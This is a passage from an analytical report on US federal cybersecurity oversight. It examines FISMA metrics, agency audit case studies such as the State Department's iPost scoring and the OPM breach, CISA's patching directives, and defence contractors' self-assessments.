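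Suppose attackers break into an agency 1,000 times in a year and its staff notice 300 of the break-ins. The agency then installs better monitoring. The next year attackers succeed 800 times and staff notice 400. Reported incidents have risen by a third even though break-ins have fallen by a fifth. Something like this may have happened in fiscal 2023, when agencies also got better at detecting and categorising attacks, according to SoS-VO's *Feds Saw More Cyberattacks but Better Detection Last Year, FISMA Report Says*. The reported total is also consistent with attacks having become more frequent.

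An agency that can't detect data leaving its systems will report few thefts and look safe, and federal agencies have had poor detection in the past. PubKGroup describes an earlier federal review in which only 27% of agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of their data. In 38% of cases, agencies could not identify how the attacker had got in, even after a breach.

The totals also differ between reports. GAO took its figure of 30,659 incidents for fiscal 2022 from OMB's report for that year. A year later, OMB gave 29,319 for the same period, according to *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024). OMB may have revised the number, or the two totals may cover different sets of agencies. The increase in 2023 is 9.9% measured against the later figure, but about 5% against the earlier one.

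The total number of incidents also doesn't reflect their severity. One 2022 incident, a failure at the Department of Agriculture, exposed personal data, including social security numbers and wages, and affected 69,708 people. It counts the same as a stolen laptop. OMB classed only three incidents that year as major, so a single bad month could double that number.

### What the graders and the graded think

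Officials know these problems well. GAO used questionnaires to ask the information officers and inspectors general of 24 agencies, this time including Defense, what they thought of the metrics.

| View | Information officers' offices | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|
| The metrics do not always accurately measure whether a programme is effective | 12 of 24 | 10 of 23 |
| The metrics should focus more on risk and less on compliance | 15 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
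| The metrics should take account of an agency's size | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The metrics should deal better with workforce problems | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Information officers have an obvious motive to criticise a system that usually gives their agencies failing grades. Inspectors general have much less motive because they assign the grades, so their doubts deserve more attention. But "do not always" is a mild criticism that would apply to almost any measurement, and about half of each group did not make it.

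Officials from several inspectors' offices said that audits should reflect how well an agency handles real security problems, not how well it writes policies. Others said that small agencies tend to get more thorough audits, because auditors in a large department with many divisions run short of time, concentrate on policies and procedures, and do limited testing in each division. If that is right, the same level can rest on much better evidence at one agency than at another.

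GAO also asked the inspectors general why programmes fail. Twenty-one of the 24 named weak management accountability, such as a failure to enforce security duties. Seven called it a significant factor and 14 called it somewhat a factor. Nineteen named a lack of resources, most often a technology budget that was too small. These answers come from auditors, and the managers they audit might well put money first.

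In January 2024 GAO recommended that OMB tie the metrics to clear goals and to the causes of failure, and make them account for risk, workforce and agency size. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. Its officials objected that separate metrics for agencies of different sizes would make comparison harder, and that nobody could measure progress if the metrics changed substantially every year. Both objections are fair, but officials also want to replace the questions, and a series is useful only if the questions stay the same. OMB does warn agencies in its *FY 2025 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025) that meeting the metrics will not by itself deal with every threat.

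In 2013, GAO objected that the metrics focused mainly on compliance and often lacked targets, and OMB and Homeland Security generally agreed. In 2024, GAO reported that agencies were raising much the same objection.

### An agency that rejected its audit

Some officials think auditors underrate their agencies. VA's deputy secretary formally rejected all 19 recommendations in the fiscal 2025 audit, saying that many of the recommended actions were already under way or complete, or did not reflect the current state of VA's programme. He added that the rejection did not mean VA saw no need for further improvement. Health and Human Services accepted seven of the ten recommendations it received.

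In VA OIG's report, outside auditors from the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen answered VA's objections with data. VA said that the recommendations on contingency planning did not reflect how mature its arrangements were. The auditors replied that 43% of its systems had not completed their annual contingency test, and that 45% of the high-impact systems had gone without a yearly functional exercise. VA also cited protections that it said made the recommendations unnecessary. It had written down several of these, but the auditors found that they were not yet in place during the audit year.

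VA had a stronger case on some points. It argued that a scan on a single day is a poor measure of a programme that finds and repairs flaws continuously, and the auditors admitted that their scans could not show how long a flaw had been on the network. They replied that some of the flaws had long been public, and that attackers were known to have exploited some of them elsewhere. They also agreed that VA had improved in several areas, including background checks and the logging of system activity.

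Four of the six recommendations that the auditors closed that year concerned records: the accuracy of security plans, the tracking of planned repairs, the evidence for closing them, and the data on background investigations. The recommendations still open include removing the accounts of departed staff, installing security updates and shielding vulnerable medical devices from the general network. The ceremony theory would predict that records get fixed first. But a security plan is also much quicker to correct than thousands of ageing devices in hospitals, so the order alone cannot show that VA put appearances first.

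### The case in favour, and the missing comparison

FISMA has its defenders. In January 2025 Young wrote that agencies had continued to make progress on President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order, though as his OMB director she could be expected to say so. The law's supporters have a better argument in a case at EPA, where an annual evaluation found specific gaps and the agency closed them. In the audit for fiscal 2023, EPA's inspector general recommended an automated way to detect unauthorised hardware on the network and better logging of events. Two years later the inspector general's office confirmed that the agency had completed all the corrective actions from that audit.

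GAO also asked officials at five agencies what had helped them. All five credited regular communication between security staff across the organisation, and features of their culture or structure, such as committed leaders. The Justice Department has a dashboard that draws live data from its security tools, and its central office meets each of its components weekly to go over repairs. The Small Business Administration requires new systems to meet minimum standards, including multi-factor login and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

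The General Services Administration, the highest scorer, prepares checklists before each audit from recurring findings and the documents that the metrics call for. It then rates itself and gives the inspector general its reasons and supporting evidence. A checklist built on past failures ought to catch repeats, so this could be careful management. But the scores would look the same if the agency were only skilled at passing audits, the habit that Power worried about.

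Opinions about what works need a comparison with agencies where things did not work, because those agencies might hold just as many meetings. GAO's sample allows little comparison of this kind. GAO chose from agencies whose five scores for 2021 added up to at least 15 out of 25, an average of level 3. Three of the five agencies in the final sample (Energy, Justice and the Small Business Administration) were rated not effective that year. GAO originally picked six agencies but dropped one because its inspector general noted inconsistencies in what the officials said.

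Size and structure probably explain part of the difference. In 2021, five of the nine independent agencies in GAO's group passed, but none of the 14 cabinet departments did. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which passed, said that a small and simple organisation makes it easier to impose requirements and fix problems. Size and structure cannot explain all of it, because the small Office of Personnel Management had some of the lowest scores in the group and three departments passed the following year.

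This evidence cannot show whether agencies are safer than they would have been without the duty to report. Congress put every agency under FISMA at once, so there is no group of similar agencies outside the act to compare them with. Over the same two decades, agencies also moved to cloud services, bought new monitoring tools and received new presidential orders on security, any of which could have raised a rating. Attackers also improved, so even if ratings had stayed flat, FISMA might have kept security from getting worse.

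The ratings also cannot be compared cleanly over time. The House committee's C for 2007, GAO's count of programme components in 2012 and the inspectors' rating of "effective" in 2022 measure different things. The five functions have since become six, with "govern" added. An agency that changed nothing between 2021 and 2025 could have moved up or down because its inspector general was asking different questions.

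## Agencies whose paperwork and security came apart

Examining a single agency avoids some of these problems, because an auditor can compare its documents with its machines at one point in time, regardless of the metrics used in other years. Such cases can show that an agency's paperwork and its actual security sometimes differ. For example, if one department earned a top grade while known flaws went unrepaired, a top grade does not guarantee repairs.

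Cases cannot show how often an agency's paperwork and security diverge, because failures attract more reports than successes. Suppose 20 of 100 agencies have a serious gap between paperwork and practice. Auditors and journalists cover 15 of those 20, but only four of the 80 without a gap. The gap would then appear in 79% of the 19 accounts, although the true rate is 20%. The sources also matter, because independent auditors described most of the failures below, while much of the good news came from the officials responsible for it.

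### Justice: an A-plus for having procedures

In May 2008 the House committee that graded agencies gave the Justice Department an A-plus for fiscal 2007. That December an audit by the department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, found that the grade "did not assess whether the Department has actually implemented these processes" (Waterman, *U.S. audit questions security of Justice Dept. computers*). The grade also did not assess how secure the computers were.

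Fine's auditors found poor access controls, outdated security patches and often outdated anti-virus software. The department also had no effective way to track repairs, apply a fix across all its divisions or list the devices on its networks, according to Nextgov's *Justice IG finds IT security vulnerabilities* (2008). Justice scanned for flaws every month. Federal News Network reported that one of Fine's four recommendations was to set up a process for fixing what the scans found. An official could truthfully report that the scans took place even if no one fixed the flaws they found.

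The department had shown the same weakness in an audit two years earlier, and it received its A-plus between the two audits. In 2006 its inspector general found that systems at several divisions were certified and had gone through a year's testing of controls. But the FBI and the firearms bureau had not fully adopted the department's process for tracking flaws and repairs, according to Nextgov's *FBI needs to step back before moving forward, IG says* (2006).

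Justice accepted Fine's findings and recommendations. It said it had since opened a centre to monitor its networks in real time, and would finish the list of devices within a month.

Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a non-profit security group, told Waterman that Justice had suffered "terribly damaging cyberattacks" because it had spent its budget on FISMA reports instead of security. That would be an extreme example of the problem the multitask model describes, but Waterman's article gives no incident or budget figure to support the claim, and Paller was promoting a rival set of security guidelines. Fine's audit supports only the narrower conclusion that a department could get the top grade without repairing the flaws it found. Outsiders can't judge how dangerous those flaws were, because most of the details are redacted in the published version.

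### Transportation: low scores, and one official's explanation

The Transportation Department may be the opposite case, an agency with poor scores and improving security. The main evidence is the account of its former chief information officer, Dan Matthews. He told Government Executive, in *FISMA Fizzles*, that the department had low scores for years while it planned how to remove duplicated certification work. He believed most agencies just hired a contractor for each system.

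His approach could leave a department with a lower grade, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 100 systems share a network. Each system needs 60 controls, and the network supplies 40 of them. Contractors who certify each system separately make 6,000 checks. A department that checks the 40 shared controls once, and the other 20 on each system, makes only 2,040. But the reorganisation takes time, and until it is finished the department has few new certifications to show. An agency that pays for all 6,000 checks can raise its grade sooner.

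Bruce Brody, a former Energy Department security official, said "you can cook the grades" and argued that most certified systems at high-scoring agencies were not secure. He also thought the grading encouraged agencies to fix a flaw on the system where a tester had found it, without checking other systems for it. Scott Charbo, then chief information officer at Homeland Security, disagreed, saying that an agency in full compliance with FISMA is secure.

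Matthews had an obvious reason to defend his low scores, and neither he nor Brody offered test results. Neglect would also have produced low scores. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FISMA 2014* (2014) reported progress but found significant weaknesses at the department, which relied on 458 systems. That audit came too late to show whether Matthews's plan had worked. His account makes it plausible that good security management can lower a compliance score, but it doesn't show that this happened at Transportation.

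### State: from 95,000 pages to a score for every office

The State Department spent heavily on certification but received four Fs and a D-minus in its first five years under FISMA. Its chief information security officer, John Streufert, calculated that the department had accumulated 95,000 pages of certification reports at about $1,400 a page, or $130 million over six years. He told a conference covered by Route Fifty that much of the information was out of date by the time the reports were finished.

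Certification was less wasteful than its price per page suggests, since the process includes some testing of controls as well as writing. It cost about $22 million a year, a little under 2% of the department's $1.2 billion technology budget for fiscal 2010. Streufert's complaint about timing is stronger, because agencies had to certify a system only every three years and new flaws appear much more often. When testers tried to break into State's systems, 80% of their successful attacks used known flaws, so the department could block many attacks by finding and fixing such flaws quickly.

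In 2008 the State Department began scanning its computers and scoring each office on the results. It built its own program, iPost, which collected data on the Windows computers on its main unclassified network and gave each machine points for every weakness, so a higher score meant more risk. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) lists ten scoring components, and the table shows seven of them as they stood in August 2010.

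| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| Known software flaw | Up to 10 each, depending on severity |
| Missing security update | 3, 6, 9 or 10 each, depending on severity |
| Out-of-date anti-virus file | 6 a day after a six-day grace period |
| Missing or unapproved version of a standard program | 5 each |
| Old password on an account that needs no smart card | 1 for each day past 60 days |
| No flaw scan of the machine for 15 days | 5, then 1 more for each further week |
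| Management software fails to report properly | 100, plus 10 a day, after a grace period |

Suppose one of an embassy's 50 computers lacks a critical update (10 points), has an anti-virus file four days past the grace period (24) and is missing a standard program (5), so it scores 39. If the other 49 have no weaknesses, the embassy's average is 39 divided by 50, or 0.78. If instead all 50 lack only the critical update, the total is 500 and the average is 10. Averages let State compare a small consulate with a large bureau.

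iPost converted the average into a letter grade, which both local administrators and senior managers saw. An administrator could look up which machines had which faults and start with those that carried the most points. If local staff could not fix something, State transferred the points to the office that could. Offices that scored C-minus or worse for three months in a row were due a warning letter.

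In the multitask model, State had raised the reward for hardening, because an hour spent installing updates now improved an office's grade within days. Streufert reported that high-risk vulnerabilities fell by 90% between July 2008 and July 2009 and the cost of certification fell by 62%. He cautioned that State did not see the scoring as a "silver bullet".

GAO examined iPost in 2010 and 2011. It concluded that the program had improved security and motivated staff to fix flaws, but warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean lower risk. iPost covered only Windows computers, leaving out firewalls, databases and about 5,000 routers and switches that an attacker might also use to get in. State had picked the ten components because existing tools could measure them. The components did not cover physical protection, contingency plans or personnel security.

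State also did not adjust its weights for software flaws to its own circumstances. It started from standard severity ratings and used a formula to widen the gap between serious and minor flaws. Officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered which attacks were likely at State or how much damage they would do. A serious flaw could therefore receive the same points on a little-used reception computer as on one that held sensitive cables.

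The scans also missed many machines. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7% reached every Windows computer at the site, while 28% reached fewer than 40% of them. The points system did little to discourage missed scans. A computer with ten of the worst flaws scored 100 points for them, but if scans kept missing it, iPost eventually deleted the old results and added points for the missed scans, starting at only 5. An office's score could therefore fall because its flaws were no longer being detected, though GAO did not report that anyone exploited this, and many of the missed machines were probably just switched off. Scores could also fall because State graded on a curve, granted exceptions or moved machines from one office to another.

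None of this disproves the 90% fall that Streufert reported. Missed scans would exaggerate the trend only if they became more common over the year, and GAO took its sample a year after the fall. The figure is best read as State's own measurement of known flaws on the Windows machines it managed to scan, not as a measure of break-ins.

State agreed with two of GAO's seven recommendations, partly agreed with two and rejected three. According to Route Fifty's *State at odds with GAO over its pioneering security system*, the department's chief financial officer, James Millette, wrote that total security was "impossible and impracticable", and State argued that more documentation would encourage "paper compliance". GAO replied that it had not asked State to monitor everything.

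State had a point about some of the documents, such as a diagram of iPost's architecture, which would not have fixed any computers. But it also refused to list in iPost who was responsible for security at each site, though a short, accurate list would have been useful. When GAO asked for those names, staff were confused about who was in charge of some offices and gave wrong answers for several. State also failed to send further warnings to 33 sites that had already received at least one and kept getting low grades.

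The State Department did this without any change in the law. Streufert suggested that FISMA might not need rewriting if agencies treated its annual assessment as a minimum. That weakens the claim that the statute itself forced agencies to prioritize paperwork, though the grades and certification rules still encouraged them to do so. Homeland Security later drew on State's scoring when it designed a monitoring system for other agencies.

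### Personnel Management: warnings before a breach

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that hackers had exposed the personal information of 21.5 million current, former and prospective federal employees (CU Times, *OPM struggles with security compliance*, 2015). Unlike Justice, OPM had not been getting good marks, and its inspector general had reported serious weaknesses since fiscal 2007.

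In June 2015, Michael Esser, the inspector general's head of audits, described OPM's security record to the House oversight committee (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). His office had first reported that OPM lacked security policies, then in 2009 that it had no central structure to enforce them. In 2010 the auditors found that OPM's authorisation files were incomplete and of poor quality. The files improved enough for the auditors to drop that concern in 2012, but the problem returned. In fiscal 2014, 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation missed the deadline.

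Those 11 of OPM's 47 major systems included two that hosted more than 65% of the systems the agency ran itself. Two others belonged to the division that handled background investigations. The inspector general's office co-owned another, which tracked audit recommendations.

Esser's office also found faults in the controls themselves. OPM staff said they scanned all servers every month, but some servers were never scanned, and some scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials. OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases. More than 95% of its workstations required a smart card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. A metric that counted only workstations would have made the login control look nearly complete. OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) also reported that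 most systems had planned repairs more than 120 days overdue.

The inspector general's reports warned OPM but failed to make it act in time. Esser told the committee that the owners of unauthorised systems faced no consequences, even though they had to pay for the authorisation work. Coglianese and Lazer's calculation would predict delay under those conditions. Esser's office recommended making compliance part of the owners' performance standards and asked the director to consider shutting the systems down. The director rejected a shutdown, according to The Washington Times (2015).

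OPM did act on some of its auditors' concerns. From 2012 it began to move security work from part-time staff in separate offices to a central team, and the inspector general downgraded the finding on management in the 2014 audit for that reason. Shutting down the background-investigation systems would have interrupted important work. Esser did not trace the theft to a lapsed authorisation, but he said that with smart-card login an attacker would have needed more than a username and password. The lack of smart-card login is therefore a more direct concern than the lapsed authorisations.

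Congress put pressure on OPM that the audit reports had not. At a later hearing before two House subcommittees, Esser blamed the breach on a "long history of systemic failures" in managing technology, CIO Dive reported. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned after the hack. But the agency's authorisation problem worsened before it improved. In April 2015 the chief information officer had issued a memo extending every authorisation that had expired or would expire by September 2016, according to the audit text that beSpacific reproduced. The inspector general did not accept the extensions as a substitute for authorisation, and OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) reported that up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorisation.

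OPM justified the pause by citing its plans to modernise its systems, but it soon scrapped that project, according to FedScoop's *Audit*. In fiscal 2016 it began an "authorization sprint" to bring every system into compliance. The inspector general later found that the sprint's assessors had lacked enough accurate and complete information to make valid risk decisions, according to GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017). Tests of the agency's main networks had probably missed flaws too.

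The sprint is good evidence for the ceremony theory, because an agency under intense pressure to fix its security signed authorisations faster than it could gather the knowledge to justify them. The staff may well have been sincere, and the inspector general thought the sprint improved matters, but a count of valid authorisations would have overstated the improvement.

OPM's records were still incomplete a decade after the breach. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) found that more than 740 controls across 35 systems were absent or only partly in place, but OPM had only 208 open repair plans. One plan may cover several controls, so the number of missing plans is unclear.

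### USAID: effective, as far as the evaluators could see

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, is a less clear case because nobody has shown that its controls failed. USAID Office of Inspector General's *FISMA* (2026) rated its security programme effective, "despite some concerns", up to 14 April 2025, the last day staff answered the evaluators' questions. Two weeks earlier, the Secretary of State had announced that USAID would stop operating as an independent agency.

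The evaluators chose six of USAID's 56 systems for certain tests. One of the six had a risk assessment eight months overdue, another had one 18 months overdue, and two lacked the required assessments of their controls. The evaluators could not establish whether USAID had a way to find and disconnect devices that broke its security rules. They checked encryption and continuous monitoring by looking at screenshots of settings and dashboards, and nobody was available to confirm that the monitoring worked as required.

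The rating had some support, because the evaluators also examined vulnerability scan results and concluded that USAID was fixing software flaws effectively. They disclosed what they could not check. But they defined an effective programme as one that was mature under that year's metrics, so the rating does not mean that the controls had passed a test. The evaluators might have served readers better by giving no overall verdict.

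USAID had also not carried out four of eight earlier recommendations, including two from the fiscal 2020 audit. All four concerned closing the accounts of people who had left or keeping records of their departure. These controls are especially important when an agency is shutting down. By the time the inspector general reported in March 2026, the evaluators had had no one at USAID to ask about them for almost a year.

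## Orders to fix specific flaws, checked by outside scanning

USAID's evaluators had to judge encryption and monitoring partly from screenshots. An outsider can check for a flaw in an internet-connected system more directly, by contacting the system and seeing how it responds. Since 2015, Homeland Security has used this kind of scanning to enforce some of its binding operational directives.

A directive names one action and usually a deadline, unlike an annual FISMA report, and CISA can rescan to see whether an internet-facing flaw remains. The State Department graded its offices on similar data but ran the scans itself. Civilian agencies have been subject to both the annual reports and the directives in the same years, so studying the directives comes closer to comparing self-reporting with outside checks than studying FISMA alone.

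### The first patching order

CISA's *BOD 15-01*, a directive issued in May 2015, covered flaws that scored ten out of ten on a standard severity scale. Attackers can typically exploit these "critical" flaws remotely and with little skill. Under the directive, Homeland Security sent each agency a weekly list of the flaws its scans had found, and the agency had 30 days to fix each critical one or explain in detail why it could not. Agencies did not have to certify their repairs, because a flaw dropped off the list once the scans stopped detecting it.

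When the directive came out, Homeland Security knew of at least 360 critical flaws that agencies had left open for more than a month, Federal News Network reported. Jeanette Manfra, a senior department official, told Congress in 2017 that since December 2015 the scans had typically found about 40 open critical flaws at any one time. That count includes flaws too new to be overdue, so if both counts cover the same systems, the number of overdue flaws had fallen by at least 89%.

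GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives repair times for the four years the directive was in force.

| Year beginning 21 May | Fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

All four years in the table come after the order, so it has no baseline. Christopher Krebs, then CISA's director, gave one in 2019 when he said that the average time agencies took to patch flaws had fallen from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. None of GAO's yearly averages is 20 days, so he may have used a different period.

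Averages also exaggerate progress when agencies are clearing a backlog. Suppose an agency fixes 100 new flaws in ten days each and also closes 20 that had been open for 400 days. Its average for the year is 75 days. The next year it again fixes 100 new flaws in ten days each, and the average drops to ten, although the agency is no faster. The median is ten days in both years. GAO's median fell from 16 days to six, which is better evidence that agencies sped up than a falling average would be.

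Homeland Security blamed the poor fourth year on the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, which furloughed many of the staff who fix flaws. The shutdown probably can't explain the whole drop. If flaws appear evenly through the year, at most 65 days' worth, or 18% of the year's flaws, had a 30-day limit that overlapped with the shutdown. Even if agencies missed the limit on all of those and met it on 85% of the rest, they would have fixed 70% of all flaws on time, but they fixed only 61%. The backlog facing returning staff might account for the difference. The directive stayed in force throughout the shutdown, so a deadline evidently has little effect without staff to meet it.

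Other things changed in 2015 too. OPM disclosed its huge breach that year, which gave every agency head a reason to ask about unpatched systems. Homeland Security was also rolling out monitoring tools inside agency networks. FCW's *DHS orders faster patching from federal agencies* (2019) reports that Krebs told Congress the tools had laid the groundwork for faster repairs.

The scanning can't be the whole explanation, because it began before the directive. OMB had told Homeland Security to scan agencies in October 2014, and agencies were already getting the weekly lists while the 360 overdue flaws were still open. Something else seems to have prompted them to act, perhaps the deadline, the OPM breach or the Secretary of Homeland Security, who delivered the early directives to other agency heads in person. Manfra thought his involvement was part of the reason the directives succeeded.

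### Shorter deadlines and a list of exploited flaws

In April 2019, CISA's directive *BOD 19-02* cut the time limit for fixing critical flaws to 15 days and set a 30-day limit for flaws rated "high", the next level of severity. Both limits run from the date a scan detects the flaw, even if the agency has not yet heard about it. An agency that misses a limit has three working days to complete a repair plan, and CISA can raise the matter with the agency's senior officials.

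Within months, CISA official Matthew Hartman said that average repair times for both levels had dropped below the new limits, according to FedTech's *DHS Order Requires Agencies to More Quickly Patch Critical IT Vulnerabilities* (2019). The averages covered only flaws that agencies had closed, so flaws left unfixed would not have raised them. Hartman also said that most agencies reported that their own policies set stricter limits, so the directive partly required what agency policies already did.

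Agencies met deadlines for fixing critical and high flaws only about half the time, according to MeriTalk's report on Homeland Security's fiscal 2020 budget papers. GAO's figure for critical flaws alone was 85% in the year from May 2017. Agencies may have given less attention to high flaws, which directive 15-01 did not cover, but the two figures may also come from different periods.

Severity is an imperfect guide to danger, because attackers never use most known flaws. Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, therefore created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA lists a flaw there if it has a standard identification number, credible evidence shows that attackers are using it, and a fix or other remedy exists. By default, CISA's *BOD 22-01* gave agencies two weeks to deal with a listed flaw, or six months if its number dated from before 2021. The directive also covered systems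 inside agency networks, and agencies were to report the status of those systems through their monitoring tools.

CISA reports good results. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley write in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in about two years. That count rises with the number of machines, so the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more is a more useful measure. It fell by 72%.

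The directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, and some agencies did miss them. The Register described an unnamed agency that was more than three months late in fixing a critical flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software. Attackers used that flaw to break in.

### Organisations outside the mandate

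The directives deserve less of the credit if everyone was patching faster in these years. CISA also scans state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that sign up for the service. They can read the same catalogue but are not ordered to act on it. Goldstein and colleagues report that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 31% among these organizations, compared with 72% at federal agencies.

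If both groups had started with half of their listed flaws exposed that long, the agencies would have ended at 14% and the volunteers at 34.5%. Assuming the agencies would have improved only as much as the volunteers without the order, the order accounts for 20.5 of their 36 points of improvement, or 57%. That share is the same for any starting level, as long as both groups share it.

This is the best evidence that the orders themselves made a difference, because both groups had the scans and the list. But the comparison is far from a controlled trial. CISA was measuring its own programme and did not publish the starting levels. Small towns that signed up for free scans may have wanted to fix their flaws but had nobody to do it, and they lacked the new monitoring tools that agencies had.

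*A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, compared agencies with a much larger group of other organisations. Agencies were 63% more likely to fix listed flaws by CISA's deadline, though press reports of the study gave 56%. Organisations met about 40% of the deadlines on average, so either figure would put agencies above 60%. The study compares the groups only after the directive took effect, so agencies might already have been quicker before it.

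Organisations under no order also seem to respond to the catalogue. In Bitsight's data, they fixed listed flaws in under 175 days on average and unlisted ones in 621, The Register reported. The listing may explain the faster fixes, but many organisations would act anyway on news that attackers are using a flaw. The effect may be fading. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, according to CyberScoop. The figure was 38% a year earlier, according to Tenable, which sells scanning software.

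### What happened where nobody scanned

GAO examined five directives in force in December 2018. CISA checked two of them by scanning. For the other three, it accepted agencies' own reports of completion, because the equipment was inside their networks or a scan could not detect the weakness.

| Directive | Required action | Check on completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-01 | Fix critical internet-facing flaws in 30 days | Scans | 58% to 87% on time, depending on the year |
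| 16-02 | Secure certain network devices in 45 days | Agencies' reports | About half done in six months; reported complete after two years |
| 17-01 | Find and remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian company | Agencies' reports | Reported complete by April 2018 |
| 18-01 | Adopt email and web security settings within a year | Scans | Each setting 83% to 99% complete; 7% of agencies had them all |
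| 18-02 | Fix serious weaknesses in the most important systems in 30 days | Agencies' reports | 36 of 196 on time |

Agencies missed deadlines under every directive except the one on Kaspersky. The network-device order shows the risk of relying on reports. Homeland Security recorded that all agencies had finished the work by October 2018, but two of the 12 agencies that GAO sampled could not demonstrate that they had. Those two may have done the work, but Homeland Security had no independent way to check.

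Scans under the email and web order showed agencies falling out of compliance, which a one-time declaration of completion would not have revealed. Six of 83 agencies met every requirement in October 2018. By May 2019, three of those six no longer did, while three others had reached full compliance, leaving the total at six.

Full compliance was a demanding standard. One agency in GAO's sample had 2,848 web hosts. If each independently had a 99.9% chance of being set up correctly, the agency would have had about a 6% chance of full compliance. More than 50 agencies also depended on email suppliers that did not let them turn off an outdated form of encryption, and Homeland Security eventually granted a temporary exception.

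Agencies met the time limit for 85% of critical flaws found by CISA's scans in the year from May 2017, but for only 18% of the serious weaknesses in their most important systems. This gap doesn't prove that they neglected what CISA didn't scan, because those weaknesses were much harder to fix. One agency had to redesign its network, which it expected to take more than a year. Proving neglect would require repair times for comparable internal flaws before and after 2015.

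Homeland Security also fell behind on its own part of that order. In fiscal 2019, it completed only 73 of the 142 required assessments of important systems, and the responsible manager said the department lacked the resources to do more.

GAO recommended that the department develop a strategy for checking selected agency reports, focused on the biggest risks. The department agreed and proposed using two existing programmes, according to FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020). GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after CISA added a risk-based approach to its written procedures in April 2021. This shows that CISA has a written control, but not how often it checks reports.

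The scans have limits. In 2019 they covered only static IPv4 addresses, mostly from lists that agencies supplied, so a server that an agency had forgotten could go unscanned. CISA can now scan beyond those lists. Scans also can't show whether an attacker got in before the agency fixed the flaw.

### Three days for the worst flaws

In June 2026 CISA replaced both patching orders with directive 26-04, which sorts flaws by four criteria:

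- whether the affected system is open to the public internet;
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue;
- whether an attacker can automate the whole attack;
- whether the attack gives full or only partial control of the system.

Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria, the last being that it gives an attacker full control, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that meeting three of the four would be enough, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Agencies have longer to fix other flaws and can leave some until the next system upgrade.

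MeriTalk reported that CISA tried the criteria on one large civilian agency and found that about 1% of its flaw instances would have to be fixed within three days, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. This is a first estimate from a single agency, and an agency with more internet-facing systems would probably have a larger urgent share.

Under the tiers, agencies may leave some flaws unfixed for now. In the multitask model, that is sensible if CISA has picked the right 1%, since staff can stop spending time on flaws that attackers are unlikely to use. CISA publishes how it rates every numbered flaw on three of the criteria, according to its *BOD 26-04* (2026), but each agency decides whether its own system is publicly exposed. An agency could therefore escape the three-day limit by classifying an exposed system as unexposed, knowingly or not, unless a scan found the system.

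The new order addresses some of the older gaps. Agencies must confirm their lists of exposed addresses and domain names every quarter and, in certain cases, check whether an attacker got in before the repair (CISA, 2026).

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers the same date to adopt matching rules. It is therefore too early for compliance results. Butera said agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline despite severe cuts to their budgets and staff, but the shutdown year is a reason to doubt this.

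### Which features seem to matter

The successful orders had a narrow target, a deadline, outside measurement and the attention of senior officials. Measurement alone did less, judging by the flaws that went unfixed before May 2015 and by the slower progress of the volunteers. It also wasn't always necessary. Agencies reported removing Kaspersky's software on time without any scans, perhaps because the task was simple and most had little or nothing to remove. Ten of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample found none.

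These data can't show how much each feature contributed, because Homeland Security usually introduced several together. Orders to fix critical flaws came with deadlines, weekly scans and reports to OMB, while the orders without scans concerned different and sometimes much harder work. Measuring each feature's effect would require varying one at a time, for example by setting a deadline for some agencies a few months before others. Researchers elsewhere have done something similar by assigning inspections at random. CISA gave every agency the same timetable for directive 26-04, so the effects of its features will be just as hard to separate.

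## Suppliers' own declarations compared with later assessments

Defence contractors resemble AI developers more closely than federal agencies do. They are private companies that compete for business, and for years they have told the government how well their own security controls work. Assessors have since checked some of those claims.

### 110 requirements and a score that can fall below zero

Since 2016 the Defense Department (DoD) has required contractors to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data with a military use. Contractors must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, which range from using strong passwords to monitoring who enters the building. A company that bids for a contract must attest that it complies or will comply, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity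 Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

The company also scores itself and enters the result in a government database, which only stores it, as SPRS's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* explains. The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* distinguishes three levels of assessment by depth and how much confidence the result deserves. Self-assessment is the lowest level, and the department has low confidence in it, according to ITG, a consulting firm.

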